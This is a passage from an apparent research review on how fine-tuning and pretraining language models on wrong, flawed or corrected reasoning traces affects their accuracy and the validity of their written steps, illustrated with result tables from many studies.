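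The effect of wrong solutions may also depend on how hard the test is. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) added failed solutions to 39,000 successful ones, for a total of 100,000. Llama-3-8B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 19.7 to 22.7 percent, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 71.3 to 70.5 percent. The mixed set was more than twice as large, so the comparison does not separate the effect of failed solutions from the effect of more data. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports no significant difference overall, but right-answer traces alone worked better on easy tasks, and a mixture of right and wrong traces worked better on hard ones. The paper suggests that wrong traces provide contrast, which helps the model tell valid reasoning from invalid. That is hard to reconcile with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every trace without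 marking the wrong ones as wrong. The wrong traces may help because they contain long, mostly competent work on hard problems.

### Where right answers clearly win

Chandra and colleagues matched the problems more closely. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem, then picked one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer wherever both existed. They also trained on solutions written by people. These are the best scores that the small Gemma-2-2B model reached on each test:

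| Test | Human solutions | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | none available | 36% | 16% |

Training on wrong-answer traces led to higher scores than training on correct human solutions on all three tests where the team could compare them. But the human solutions were a weak baseline, because training on them improved the model little. Gemma-2-2B scored 17 percent on MATH after that training, the same as it had scored before any fine-tuning when the prompt contained four worked examples.

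The comparison between right-answer and wrong-answer traces is more informative, and on MATH, training on right-answer traces gave clearly better results. When Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the average scores were 16.2 percent after training on human solutions, 18.3 percent after wrong-answer traces and 22.3 percent after right-answer traces, with little variation between runs.

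The gap was largest on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target by arithmetic, using each of three or four given numbers once. All three models were about twice as accurate after training on right-answer traces as after training on wrong-answer traces (38 against 21 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 34 against 18 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B). Training on wrong-answer traces still helped somewhat, since the untrained models solved no puzzles without examples in the prompt and between 6 and 16 percent with four examples.

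One published Countdown puzzle suggests why the errors do so much harm in this task. The goal is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. The right-answer trace subtracts 50 from 86 to get 36, adds 63 to get 99, and subtracts 42. The wrong-answer trace computes 86 − 42 = 44, considers 63 − 6 = 57, fails to make a 6, and submits an equation that equals 31. Finding the sequence of operations is the whole task in Countdown, so a trace with a wrong answer usually has no working plan to imitate, whereas a wrong solution to a word problem can have the right plan and a slip in the last line. The wrong-answer trace here also demonstrates submitting an answer without checking it.

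### Sound steps before a wrong answer

As in the word-problem case, many traces with wrong answers consist mostly of good reasoning, which may be one reason the effects elsewhere are mild. Most of the wrong-answer traces that Chandra and colleagues read by hand had only minor problems, like the miscount that leads to 15 in the course problem.

Yu and colleagues concede that many of their wrong-answer traces are also nearly correct. Their example is the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The wrong trace cancels each numerator with the next denominator, which is a good method for a model to learn, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

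If this explanation is right, damage to the reasoning itself should cost more than a wrong final answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 4,618 long traces in which another model tries an approach, doubts it, backtracks and checks. They then damaged the traces in various ways and repeated the training:

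| Training traces | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Right answers, undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Right answers, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Right answers, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Right answers, a third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Right answers, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Right answers, all steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

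Li and colleagues describe the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers as small, but it is a third of the improvement that undamaged traces gave, a much larger share than Yu and colleagues found. About 2.5 of those points come from a single contest with 30 problems, of which one model solved 12 and the other 9, so the true loss could easily be smaller or larger.

The harm from shuffling is much clearer. Shuffling all the steps wiped out the improvement, even though each step was still intact and on topic. The model then began more than 92 percent of its answers with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A model trained on steps borrowed from other traces wrote "Case 2" without any Case 1. In both experiments, the models learned the phrases used in careful reasoning but not how to connect the steps.

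The result with random digits seems stranger, because randomising 70 percent of the digits in a trace fills it with false arithmetic yet does little harm. A short calculation suggests why. The correct digit survives 30 percent of the time and comes up by chance another 7 percent, so it appears 37 percent of the time, while each of the nine other digits appears only 7 percent of the time. A model that learns these frequencies and always writes the most probable digit will still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, the correct one is no more likely than the others, and accuracy collapses. The errors in this experiment are purely random, so it does not show the effect of a false rule that gives the same wrong digit every time.

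Something similar may have protected the models in Yu and colleagues' study. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base could solve about 13 percent of the 3,000 training problems. It solved 34.6 percent after training on wrong answers to those problems, compared with 36.4 percent after training on right answers. If the wrong traces for a problem ended in many different answers, no single wrong answer would have appeared often. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the wrong answers agreed.

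Chandra and colleagues went further and instructed Gemma-2-27B to solve the MATH training problems with invented formulas and faulty logic at every step, without disclosing that the reasoning was flawed. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3.

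The team mixed these traces with right-answer traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture:

| Share of traces flawed throughout | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

A higher share of flawed traces also means fewer sound ones, which could explain part of the decline. It cannot explain the last row, where training only on flawed traces left the model below the 12 percent it scored with no fine-tuning and no examples in the prompt. Making a quarter of the traces flawed lowered the score about as much as replacing all the right-answer traces with ordinary wrong-answer ones, which gave 19 percent.

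The steps in a trace matter a good deal. Most plausible but mistaken rationales probably fall between the two kinds of trace that Chandra and colleagues tested. Few people would believe the lemonade solution, but the double-counting solution to the course problem is believable even though its method is wrong.

### Skills the model already has

Sound steps cannot fully explain these gains, because some of them come from too little training to teach much mathematics. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten step-by-step solutions for each of five tests. Its average score rose from 37.8 to 64.0 percent, close to the 66.7 percent that an elaborate training method had achieved. Ten solutions with wrong answers raised it nearly as much, to 62.6 percent. Other random sets of ten correct examples gave similar results, and thousands of examples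 brought no further improvement.

Ten problems cannot cover school and university mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the test problems. The examples prompted it to lay out its work in a way that helped it solve them. An unhelpful format can also do harm. Training on ten correct answers with no working cut the score to 8.3 percent, far below the score after training on wrong worked solutions.

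A slightly larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training a base model on 50 solutions with wrong answers brought out its reasoning about as well as training it on 50 with right answers.

Short training on format does not help every model. With the same kind of ten-example training, Yang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 24.1 to 46.9 percent on a slightly wider set of tests, but DeepSeek-Math-7B went only from 9.9 to 10.2 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 3.7 to 3.9 percent. A version of the DeepSeek model that its developers had fine-tuned at length scored 37.8 percent, so the model could improve but apparently needed more than brief training on format. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model stayed at 59.2 percent, perhaps because it was already using the skills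 it had.

Yu and colleagues found further evidence that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing skill. They trained two models, each on repeated solutions to problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts (444 problems for one model and 643 for the other). The models improved almost as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems. The variety of problems also made little difference, as Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.8 percent whether the solutions came from 500 problems or 16,000.

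Ren, Wang and colleagues show in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) that skills can also carry over from one task to another if the model is strong enough. They trained models on long traces from Countdown, a number puzzle, and tested them on competition problems from MATH. Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.5 percent, though Countdown could hardly have taught it how to solve those problems directly. The weaker InternLM2.5-20B-Base rose only from 53.7 to 54.5 percent. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the traces without gaining much accuracy.

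This helps explain why Chandra and colleagues' models did so much worse on Countdown when trained on traces with errors. Prompting a model with four examples gives a rough idea of what it can do once it knows the format. With such a prompt, Gemma-2-2B could solve 25 percent of the GSM8K problems but only 6 percent of the Countdown puzzles. It already had more skill at word problems, and training on wrong-answer traces worked as well for those as training on right ones. For the puzzles, it had to learn much of the method from the traces, and wrong traces rarely contained a method.

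### Text in a familiar style

Chandra and colleagues favour another explanation for why training on human solutions worked less well. A model finds text by a related model more predictable than text by a person, and they argue that this makes it easier to learn from. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, compared with 0.57 on right-answer traces and 0.58 on wrong-answer ones. Predictability could therefore explain why both kinds of trace beat the human solutions, but not why right-answer traces did better than wrong-answer ones, since the two were almost equally predictable.

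To test the idea, the team had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions while keeping their logic. Training on the paraphrased solutions raised Gemma-2-2B from 17 to 20 percent on MATH and Gemma-2-9B from 30 to 37 percent, above the 34 percent Gemma-2-9B reached with right-answer traces. Training on rewritten programs raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 28 to 46 percent on MBPP.

The gains are real, but their cause is less certain. Rewriting the mathematics solutions lowered their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for a gain of up to seven points. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the rewritten solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt specifies, while the human original does not. Some of the improvement may come from practice with that format.

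Other results show that familiarity alone does not make traces useful for training. The traces with invented formulas had a starting loss of 0.59, so they were about as familiar as the right-answer traces, but training on them gave the worst accuracy of all. A model's own writing should be the most familiar text to it, yet Gemma-2-2B reached only 15 percent on MATH after training on 7,044 of its own wrong-answer traces, compared with 19 percent after training on 6,076 from the 27-billion-parameter model.

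Correct solutions in an unhelpful style can also do harm. NuminaMath is a large public collection of competition problems with short solutions. When Li and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath solutions, its average on the four mathematics tests fell from 56.7 to 43.8 percent. Ren and colleagues, who class NuminaMath as low-quality data, found that training on it lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's scores from 77.8 to 74.8 percent on MATH and from 37.5 to 20.4 percent on a programming test. They improved both scores with short solutions that a Qwen model had written and a program had checked, so short solutions are not always harmful. NuminaMath and the Qwen-written collection differ in authorship as well as quality, so it is unclear from this comparison whether errors or style caused the damage.

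Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared training on traces from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek traces were more predictable, so training on them reached a much lower loss, but it gave worse results on reasoning tests. The team attributes the difference to how the two models reason, which loss evidently measures poorly.

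Familiar style has the weakest support of the three explanations. It may well help a model learn from sound reasoning, but it doesn't make up for bad reasoning. Existing skill explains the most in the Qwen models, which improve after training on almost any orderly solution. Sound intermediate steps matter most where the model has less skill, as on Countdown.

### From fine-tuning traces to forum posts

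These fine-tuning results don't show that wrong forum posts are harmless in pretraining. When a capable model gets a problem wrong, it has usually made a slip in a long, orderly solution. A person who posts a wrong explanation may have misunderstood the method, and others who share the misunderstanding will post the same mistake. As far as anyone has checked, the solutions used in the fine-tuning experiments contain few errors of this second kind, and Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local faults in otherwise structured reasoning.

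Pretraining also differs from fine-tuning, which is so forgiving because the model already has the skill being trained. Ten examples can bring out a skill only if the model has already learned it, and most of that learning happens in pretraining. Krestnikov's models started with no skills, and in them the correct rule had no general advantage over a false rule that was equally common and consistent.

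Average test scores could hide this kind of harm even in fine-tuned models. Suppose a model learns from wrong solutions to write out its work more carefully, but also learns to use the double-counting method on every "at least one" problem. It would do better on most problems and worse on a few, so its average score would rise. The fine-tuning studies mostly report such averages, and they did not test whether models repeated the mistakes in their training data.

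The harm might also appear only after further training. A model that looks nearly as good after training on wrong answers could still be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions to school problems before applying reinforcement learning. (They call the first stage mid-training, though it uses a small set of chosen examples.) Varied solutions improved the final model, so what a model imitates first can affect how much it gains later. But their method discards solutions with wrong answers before fine-tuning, and Chandra and colleagues leave the effect of unverified traces on reinforcement learning to future work.

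The closest thing to a direct test on web text uses junk instead of mistaken explanations. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models on Twitter posts, varying the share of junk. In one series, accuracy on a set of science questions fell as that share grew, from 72.1 percent with no junk to 57.2 percent with only junk. The models most often failed by cutting their reasoning short or skipping it. A post's popularity predicted the damage better than its length did.

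In this study, next-token training on tweets that people really wrote did lasting harm to the models' reasoning. But tweets seldom explain anything step by step, so the harm may have come mostly from a lack of reasoning to imitate, rather than from errors. A long forum post with a tidy but mistaken derivation, by contrast, contains plenty of reasoning with an error in the middle.

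## Which errors do harm, and can corrected errors help?

An error in the middle of a derivation can stay local or propagate to later steps. Suppose a forum user solves the course problem by the sound method but writes 60 ÷ 6 = 12 when counting the ways to choose three courses from five. If the next line is still 10 − 1 = 9, perhaps because the 12 was only a typo, the error is local. If the next line is 12 − 1 = 11, the error has propagated.

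By this definition, the slip that led to 15 is also a propagated error, because the miscount goes into the total. The error in the double-counting solution affects more of the work, because the writer starts with a faulty plan and carries it out in the remaining steps with no arithmetic mistakes.

### Local and propagated errors

In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) compared local and propagated errors by fine-tuning Pythia-410m, a small open model, on arithmetic and on finding the median of a list. A program wrote the training traces by working through a standard method line by line. They made local errors by changing digits or deleting lines in the finished traces, and propagated errors by changing numbers while the program was still calculating, so that later steps used the changed values.

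The model learned addition perfectly even when 70 percent of the digits in every trace were wrong, and failed only at 90 percent. At that rate, the correct digit is no more common than any other, if an altered digit always differs from the original. Accuracy on addition fell to 60 percent when the traces lacked about three-quarters of their lines, but was 91 percent when they had no working at all.

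Propagated errors did harm at lower error rates. Accuracy on every task collapsed once the program altered more than half of the new numbers. When it altered around 30 percent, the model could no longer reliably learn to divide by two, which is needed to find some medians. GPT-4, which was given six worked examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, was more sensitive to altered digits and failed after even a few examples with propagated errors.

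Havrilla and Iyer suggest that when one line is wrong, a model can still use earlier correct lines that also determine the next step. After a propagated error, it has fewer correct lines to use. They advise developers to remove documents with many propagated errors and to worry less about local ones.

The two error rates are not directly comparable. Altering one number during the calculation can change dozens of later digits and often made the traces longer, so the extra harm may come from the amount of wrong text. The errors were also random changes to a correct method, not misunderstandings, and the study did not test pretraining.

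The result for local errors has held up in a much larger model. Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model also tolerated traces with 70 percent of their digits randomised. There is less evidence on propagated errors. In the closest later test, Chandra and colleagues made whole traces flawed and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed traces grew, but they did not compare propagated errors with local ones.

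Other researchers have planted errors in traces at test time to see how trained models would continue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models silently bypassed the error in 45.3 percent of 21,238 continuations, openly corrected it in 26.9 percent and built on it in 27.8 percent. They built on errors more often when the task was hard for them. With the same five kinds of planted error, they did so 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, than on exam questions from MMLU. On the easy word problems of GSM8K, models bypassed 94.5 percent of errors.

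An error is therefore more likely to stay local when the model could have solved the problem without the trace. If training works the same way, mistaken explanations should do the most harm on subjects a model has not yet learned, as they did on the Countdown puzzles.

A late error can do more harm than an early one. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 51.7 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for one in the second step. The paper suggests that models become more committed to a line of reasoning as they go. A simpler explanation is that the last number is nearly the answer, so the model has no later step in which to recover.

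### Problems whose every step a program can check

Studying errors and corrections in detail requires problems whose steps a program can check. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) introduced a collection of such problems called iGSM. They resemble school word problems, but a program generates them and records which quantities depend on which.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a math problem about manatees in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh.

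Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which counts as 16 because iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23. This keeps the numbers small, so that failures reflect reasoning more than arithmetic. The total is 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves a remainder of 14. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which the solver must ignore.

A program can check that each step uses only quantities computed earlier, that these are the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step answers the question. Researchers can also set the difficulty by choosing the number of operations. In the easier of two standard versions, they train models on problems with up to 15 operations and test them on problems with up to 23. The models train from scratch on these problems alone, so this is a form of pretraining, though on a tiny scale and on one kind of text.

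Puduppully and colleagues tested the effect of fairly local damage by shuffling some of the words and symbols in iGSM training traces. On the hardest problems, a model trained on clean traces scored 58.0 percent. The score was 60.1 percent with 10 percent shuffled and 27.8 percent with 30 percent shuffled. The model trained with 30 percent shuffled still scored 98.6 percent on problems no longer than those in training, so easy tests can hide the damage.

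### Pretraining on errors and their corrections

The most common reasoning mistake on iGSM is to start computing a quantity before its inputs are known. In the marsh problem, this would mean starting on the total before counting the organs in one manatee. Part 2.1 found that many such mistakes are systematic, and that some can be detected in the model's activations before it writes its first step.

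Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, pretrained models on solutions that contained this mistake and its immediate correction. Before each step, with probability *r*, their program inserted the name of a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker that means "go back". It could then insert another false start with the same probability, and so on until the correct step. The average number of false starts before each step is

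$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

which comes to one per step when *r* is 0.5. The team tried rates from 0.01 to 0.5. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data saw fewer problems.

They also tried "fake" errors, which are easier to produce because they require no understanding of the problem. For these, the program picked a later step of the correct solution at random, inserted its opening too early and retracted it. Some of these steps could in fact be computed at that point, so the correction sometimes rejected a valid step. The table gives accuracy on problems with 23 operations:

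| Probability of a false start | Real errors | Fake errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 61.1% |

Models trained on real errors with corrections clearly outperformed those trained on error-free data, even at the highest error rate. Fake errors worked almost as well at moderate rates, but at a rate of 0.5 they left the model worse than one that had seen no errors. Ye and colleagues do not explain the drop, but a likely cause is that retractions become uninformative when so many valid steps are retracted.

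The models made few errors of their own after training. With a training rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and with a rate of 0.5, two to four times. Excluding the false starts from the loss, so that the models were never trained to produce them, made the models go back less often but barely changed accuracy.

The errors did not dominate because each one was rarer than a correct continuation, as with partly randomised digits. Suppose two correct steps and eight false starts are possible at some point in a solution, and *r* is 0.5. Each correct step then follows about 25 percent of the time, and each false start about 6 percent. Ye and colleagues tested only random errors like these, not coherent ones.

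### Why fine-tuning gave less

Ye and colleagues also took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it on solutions with corrected errors, at a rate of 0.2. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Depending on the settings, accuracy on the 23-operation problems was between 63 and 79 percent, compared with 77.7 percent before fine-tuning. Training all the parameters raised accuracy to 88.3 percent, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. LoRA therefore seems to fall short because the model has to change too much, not because the corrected errors come after pretraining.

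Detecting errors was much easier to learn. After a light adjustment, the model trained on error-free data could recognise with 99 percent accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. When the team used this signal to make the model redo suspect steps, its solution accuracy rose only to about 80 percent. A perfect detector would have helped much more, because even a detector with a 1 percent error rate has many chances to be wrong in a long solution.

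In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small pretrained models on multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku and found a similar gap. A fifth of the training traces contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. Compared with training on clean traces, training on this mix added less than 5 points on multiplication. On sudoku it added about 10 points for two models and nothing for the third.

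The models learned to catch planted errors but did not reliably catch or correct the errors that models make naturally. On sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94 percent of planted errors and 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78 percent of natural errors but corrected only 40 percent. When it recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

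The planted errors were realistic, since the program that made them could reproduce over 95 percent of the natural errors exactly. But the program placed them at random, whereas a model makes its own errors where its calculation is unreliable. A second attempt at the same point will therefore often go wrong in the same way.

In longer traces, corrected errors made no measurable difference. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected two traces for each of about 6,000 mathematics problems. One reached a wrong answer before correcting it, and the other reached the right answer and then only confirmed it. Two models were fine-tuned on mixtures containing 0 to 100 percent of the first kind. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 25.6 and 27.3 percent and Qwen2.5-7B between 43.1 and 44.8 percent, with no trend in either. Once the models had written a wrong answer, their next answer was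 right only 4 to 6 percent of the time, whatever the mixture.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a much better result. Fine-tuning on traces that contain errors and their corrections reduced models' tendency to overlook their own errors by 76.0 percent. Training on subjects other than mathematics also helped with mathematics, so the paper concludes that the data activates a general habit of correction rather than supplying new knowledge.

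These results are compatible if fine-tuning can teach a model to look for errors but adds little to its ability to fix them. A model that can already fix errors may only need to learn to look for them. Wu and colleagues' small models learned to look for errors but often couldn't fix them. Both kinds of trace in Kang and colleagues' experiment already contained plenty of rechecking, so adding real corrections may have taught nothing new.

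### Training small models to repair rationales

In the experiments so far, the model usually had to notice the error as well as correct it. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, separated these two steps. GPT-3.5 wrote a correct and a faulty rationale for each training question, with similar reasoning but different conclusions. In one task, the small student model learned to write the correct rationale, state that it was right and give the answer. In the other, it received the faulty rationale, labelled as wrong, and learned to write the correct one, so it was never trained to produce the faulty text.

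The method also gives more weight to examples on which the student does well. The weight falls as this quantity rises:

$$L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a| = 2\max(L_r, L_a)$$

Here *L*ᵣ is the student's loss on the rationale and *L*ₐ is its loss on the answer. An example therefore gets less weight if either part is hard to predict. This should reduce the influence of rationales that do not support their answers, but it will also reduce the influence of sound but difficult examples.

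On BIG-Bench Hard, the student LLaMA2-7B scored 58.5 percent after ordinary distillation, 63.1 percent with the correction task added, and 69.8 percent with both the correction task and the weighting. A stronger student, Mistral-7B, improved less, from 72.5 to 75.2 percent. In ratings by other language models, LLaMA2-7B's rationales supported the correct answer 70.2 percent of the time, up from 59.3 percent. The correction task also gave the student extra training in writing correct rationales, which could account for some of the gain.

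The student did not learn to tell good rationales from bad ones. When Xie and colleagues had it check its own rationales and revise those it judged wrong, its accuracy did not change significantly, and they describe it as "almost incapable" of such checking. When they told it which of its answers were wrong, it corrected 15 to 30 percent of them. That figure overstates its skill because many of the questions were multiple-choice, so it could correct some answers just by picking another option, which would always be right when there were only two.

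### When a forum thread contains the correction

Ye and colleagues argue that ordinary web articles rarely show a mistake followed by its correction, because writers who notice a mistake delete it. In a forum thread, however, the double-counting answer to the course problem can stay online for years above a reply that explains the error.

Models learn some ability to correct errors during ordinary pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI gave 40 checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 models faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait", using six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. Later checkpoints generally recovered from more errors than earlier ones.

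With the models' own errors, the figure was 154 of 240. Requiring only one success is a lenient test, but the questions were hard, since every checkpoint of the same size had failed them. The study doesn't identify which documents the models learned this from, so forum threads are only one possible source.

Corrections in a thread should also be less useful than those in Ye and colleagues' data, because the reply comes after the whole solution instead of straight after the bad step, and other comments may come between them. Some replies also "correct" a valid answer. The results with fake errors suggest that a model can tolerate a moderate number of these false corrections but not a large number.

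The most important difference is that people often make the same mistake. If most threads about the course problem open with the answer 12, next-token training favours 12 as the first answer, even if a reply always corrects it. The model mainly learns from the replies what to write after a wrong answer, so a chat assistant that gives one solution and stops would never produce the correction.

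## Do models trained on bad explanations write steps that support their answers?

A chat assistant usually shows steps with its answer, and some readers may take those steps as the reason for the answer. Those readers assume that the steps are a correct derivation (trace validity) and that they reflect the computation that produced the answer (faithfulness). Researchers can measure validity exactly in small models trained from scratch on artificial problems, but most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from finished models whose training data are largely secret.

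### Right answers with invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, the generated school problems whose every step a program can check. One model saw only valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, nearly all its right answers came with valid traces, but on longer problems many did not:

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
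|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The 750 traces that make up the 31.6 percent have very different faults. The program could not parse 352 of them. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but still produced the right value. In the manatee problem, for example, a model might add the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in each manatee. These numbers are equal in the problem, so the sum is correct, but the trace fails the check.

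In 119 traces, a later step multiplied a wrong value by zero, and in 20 a wrong value led to the right answer by luck. By this count, only about 6 percent of the right answers came with a readable trace that contained a wrong value. That is much less alarming than 31.6 percent, though using the wrong quantity is still a fault when its value matches the right one only by coincidence. Just over half of the 750 traces also had correct format and arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault in those only by checking them against the problem.

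More training may not stop models from giving right answers with wrong traces. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a phase that ends once a model has trained long enough. But when Puduppully and colleagues doubled the training, the share of right answers with valid traces on the hardest problems rose only from 68 to 71 percent.

They also tested whether a trace without unnecessary steps is a sign of planning. Models trained on iGSM usually compute only the quantities they need, and Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* took this as evidence that they plan ahead. But the traces they were trained on had no unnecessary steps either. When a model was instead trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40 percent of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 percent after normal training.

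When the team kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity, the normally trained model added unnecessary steps to only a few percent of its correct solutions, but about nine in ten of those steps belonged to the solution of the original question. Some of what looks like planning is therefore a habit the model learned from the form of its training problems.

### Useful traces that nobody can read

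An invalid trace can still help a model reach its answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on clean traces and another on traces with 10 percent of their sentences shuffled. The second model was as accurate as the first, but none of its traces passed the check. It had learned to open with a scrambled block and continue with normal steps.

The scrambled block still contains the names and values from the missing steps, so later steps may be able to use them. With 30 percent of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9 percent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7 percent for a model trained to give answers with no trace, so the unreadable traces must have helped. The team therefore warns that an invalid trace does not prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model, though they did not measure faithfulness.

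### Traces that belong to another problem

Scrambling leaves the right information in the trace. A harsher test is to pair each training problem with its own correct answer but with the trace of an unrelated problem. On iGSM, a model trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly.

That figure is less surprising given that the model trained with no traces scored 88 percent. The irrelevant traces that the swapped-trace model wrote did not improve its accuracy. Both models could answer nearly every problem with up to four operations, and short problems dominate the average. The swapped-trace model scored 20 percent on 15-operation problems and 16 to 17 percent on longer ones, barely above the 15 percent that a model would get by always answering 0 (a common answer, because any multiplication by zero gives zero).

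Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, got a very different result with mazes. They trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces recorded runs of A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. Each line of a trace adds a cell to the list of candidates or marks one as explored, and gives the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. A program can replay these lines to find any illegal step.

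The team used two kinds of training maze, one with branching corridors that never form loops and one with randomly placed walls. They also tested the models on mazes of other kinds, including open caves. The table compares the results with those for iGSM:

| Test | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| iGSM, 23 operations | 17.7% | 58.0% | 17.4% |
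| Trained and tested on loop-free mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Trained on loop-free mazes, tested on caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Trained and tested on random-wall mazes | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Trained on random-wall mazes, tested on caves | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces solved mazes far more accurately than models trained without traces, and often more accurately than models trained on correct ones, even on unfamiliar kinds of maze. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced only some of the correct traces with irrelevant ones, accuracy was lower than with either kind alone, though it recovered as the share replaced approached 100 percent. They conclude that consistency in the traces matters more for accuracy than correctness.

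### Why the two studies disagree

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made their problems unfamiliar in different ways. The caves have a new layout, but the grid is the same size. A harder iGSM problem has a longer chain of operations, each depending on the result of an earlier one. A model can carry out only so many successive operations before it writes the next token, so it has to write down intermediate results when the chain is long. A trace from another problem contains none of the results the model needs.

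This would also explain why swapped traces helped so much on familiar mazes. Even meaningless extra tokens let a model do more computation, and earlier research found that they help mainly when the parts of a task can be worked out in parallel. Exploring many branches of a maze may be such a task, whereas a chain of sums is not.

It is less clear why models trained on correct traces did *worse* than those trained on swapped ones. They may have learned to depend on their traces. An A\* trace can run to thousands of tokens, and one wrong line could lead such a model to a wrong path, while a model that finds the path without using its trace would be unaffected. Models trained on correct traces also sometimes kept writing until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a path.

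Valmeekam and colleagues also tested models on mazes that need longer searches, which more closely match the harder iGSM problems. A model trained on correct traces solved 67.8 percent of mazes of familiar difficulty and 16.2 percent of the hardest. The share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 87.9 to 51.8 percent, similar to the drop on iGSM. Testing a model trained on swapped traces on the same mazes would show whether irrelevant traces stop helping when the search gets longer.

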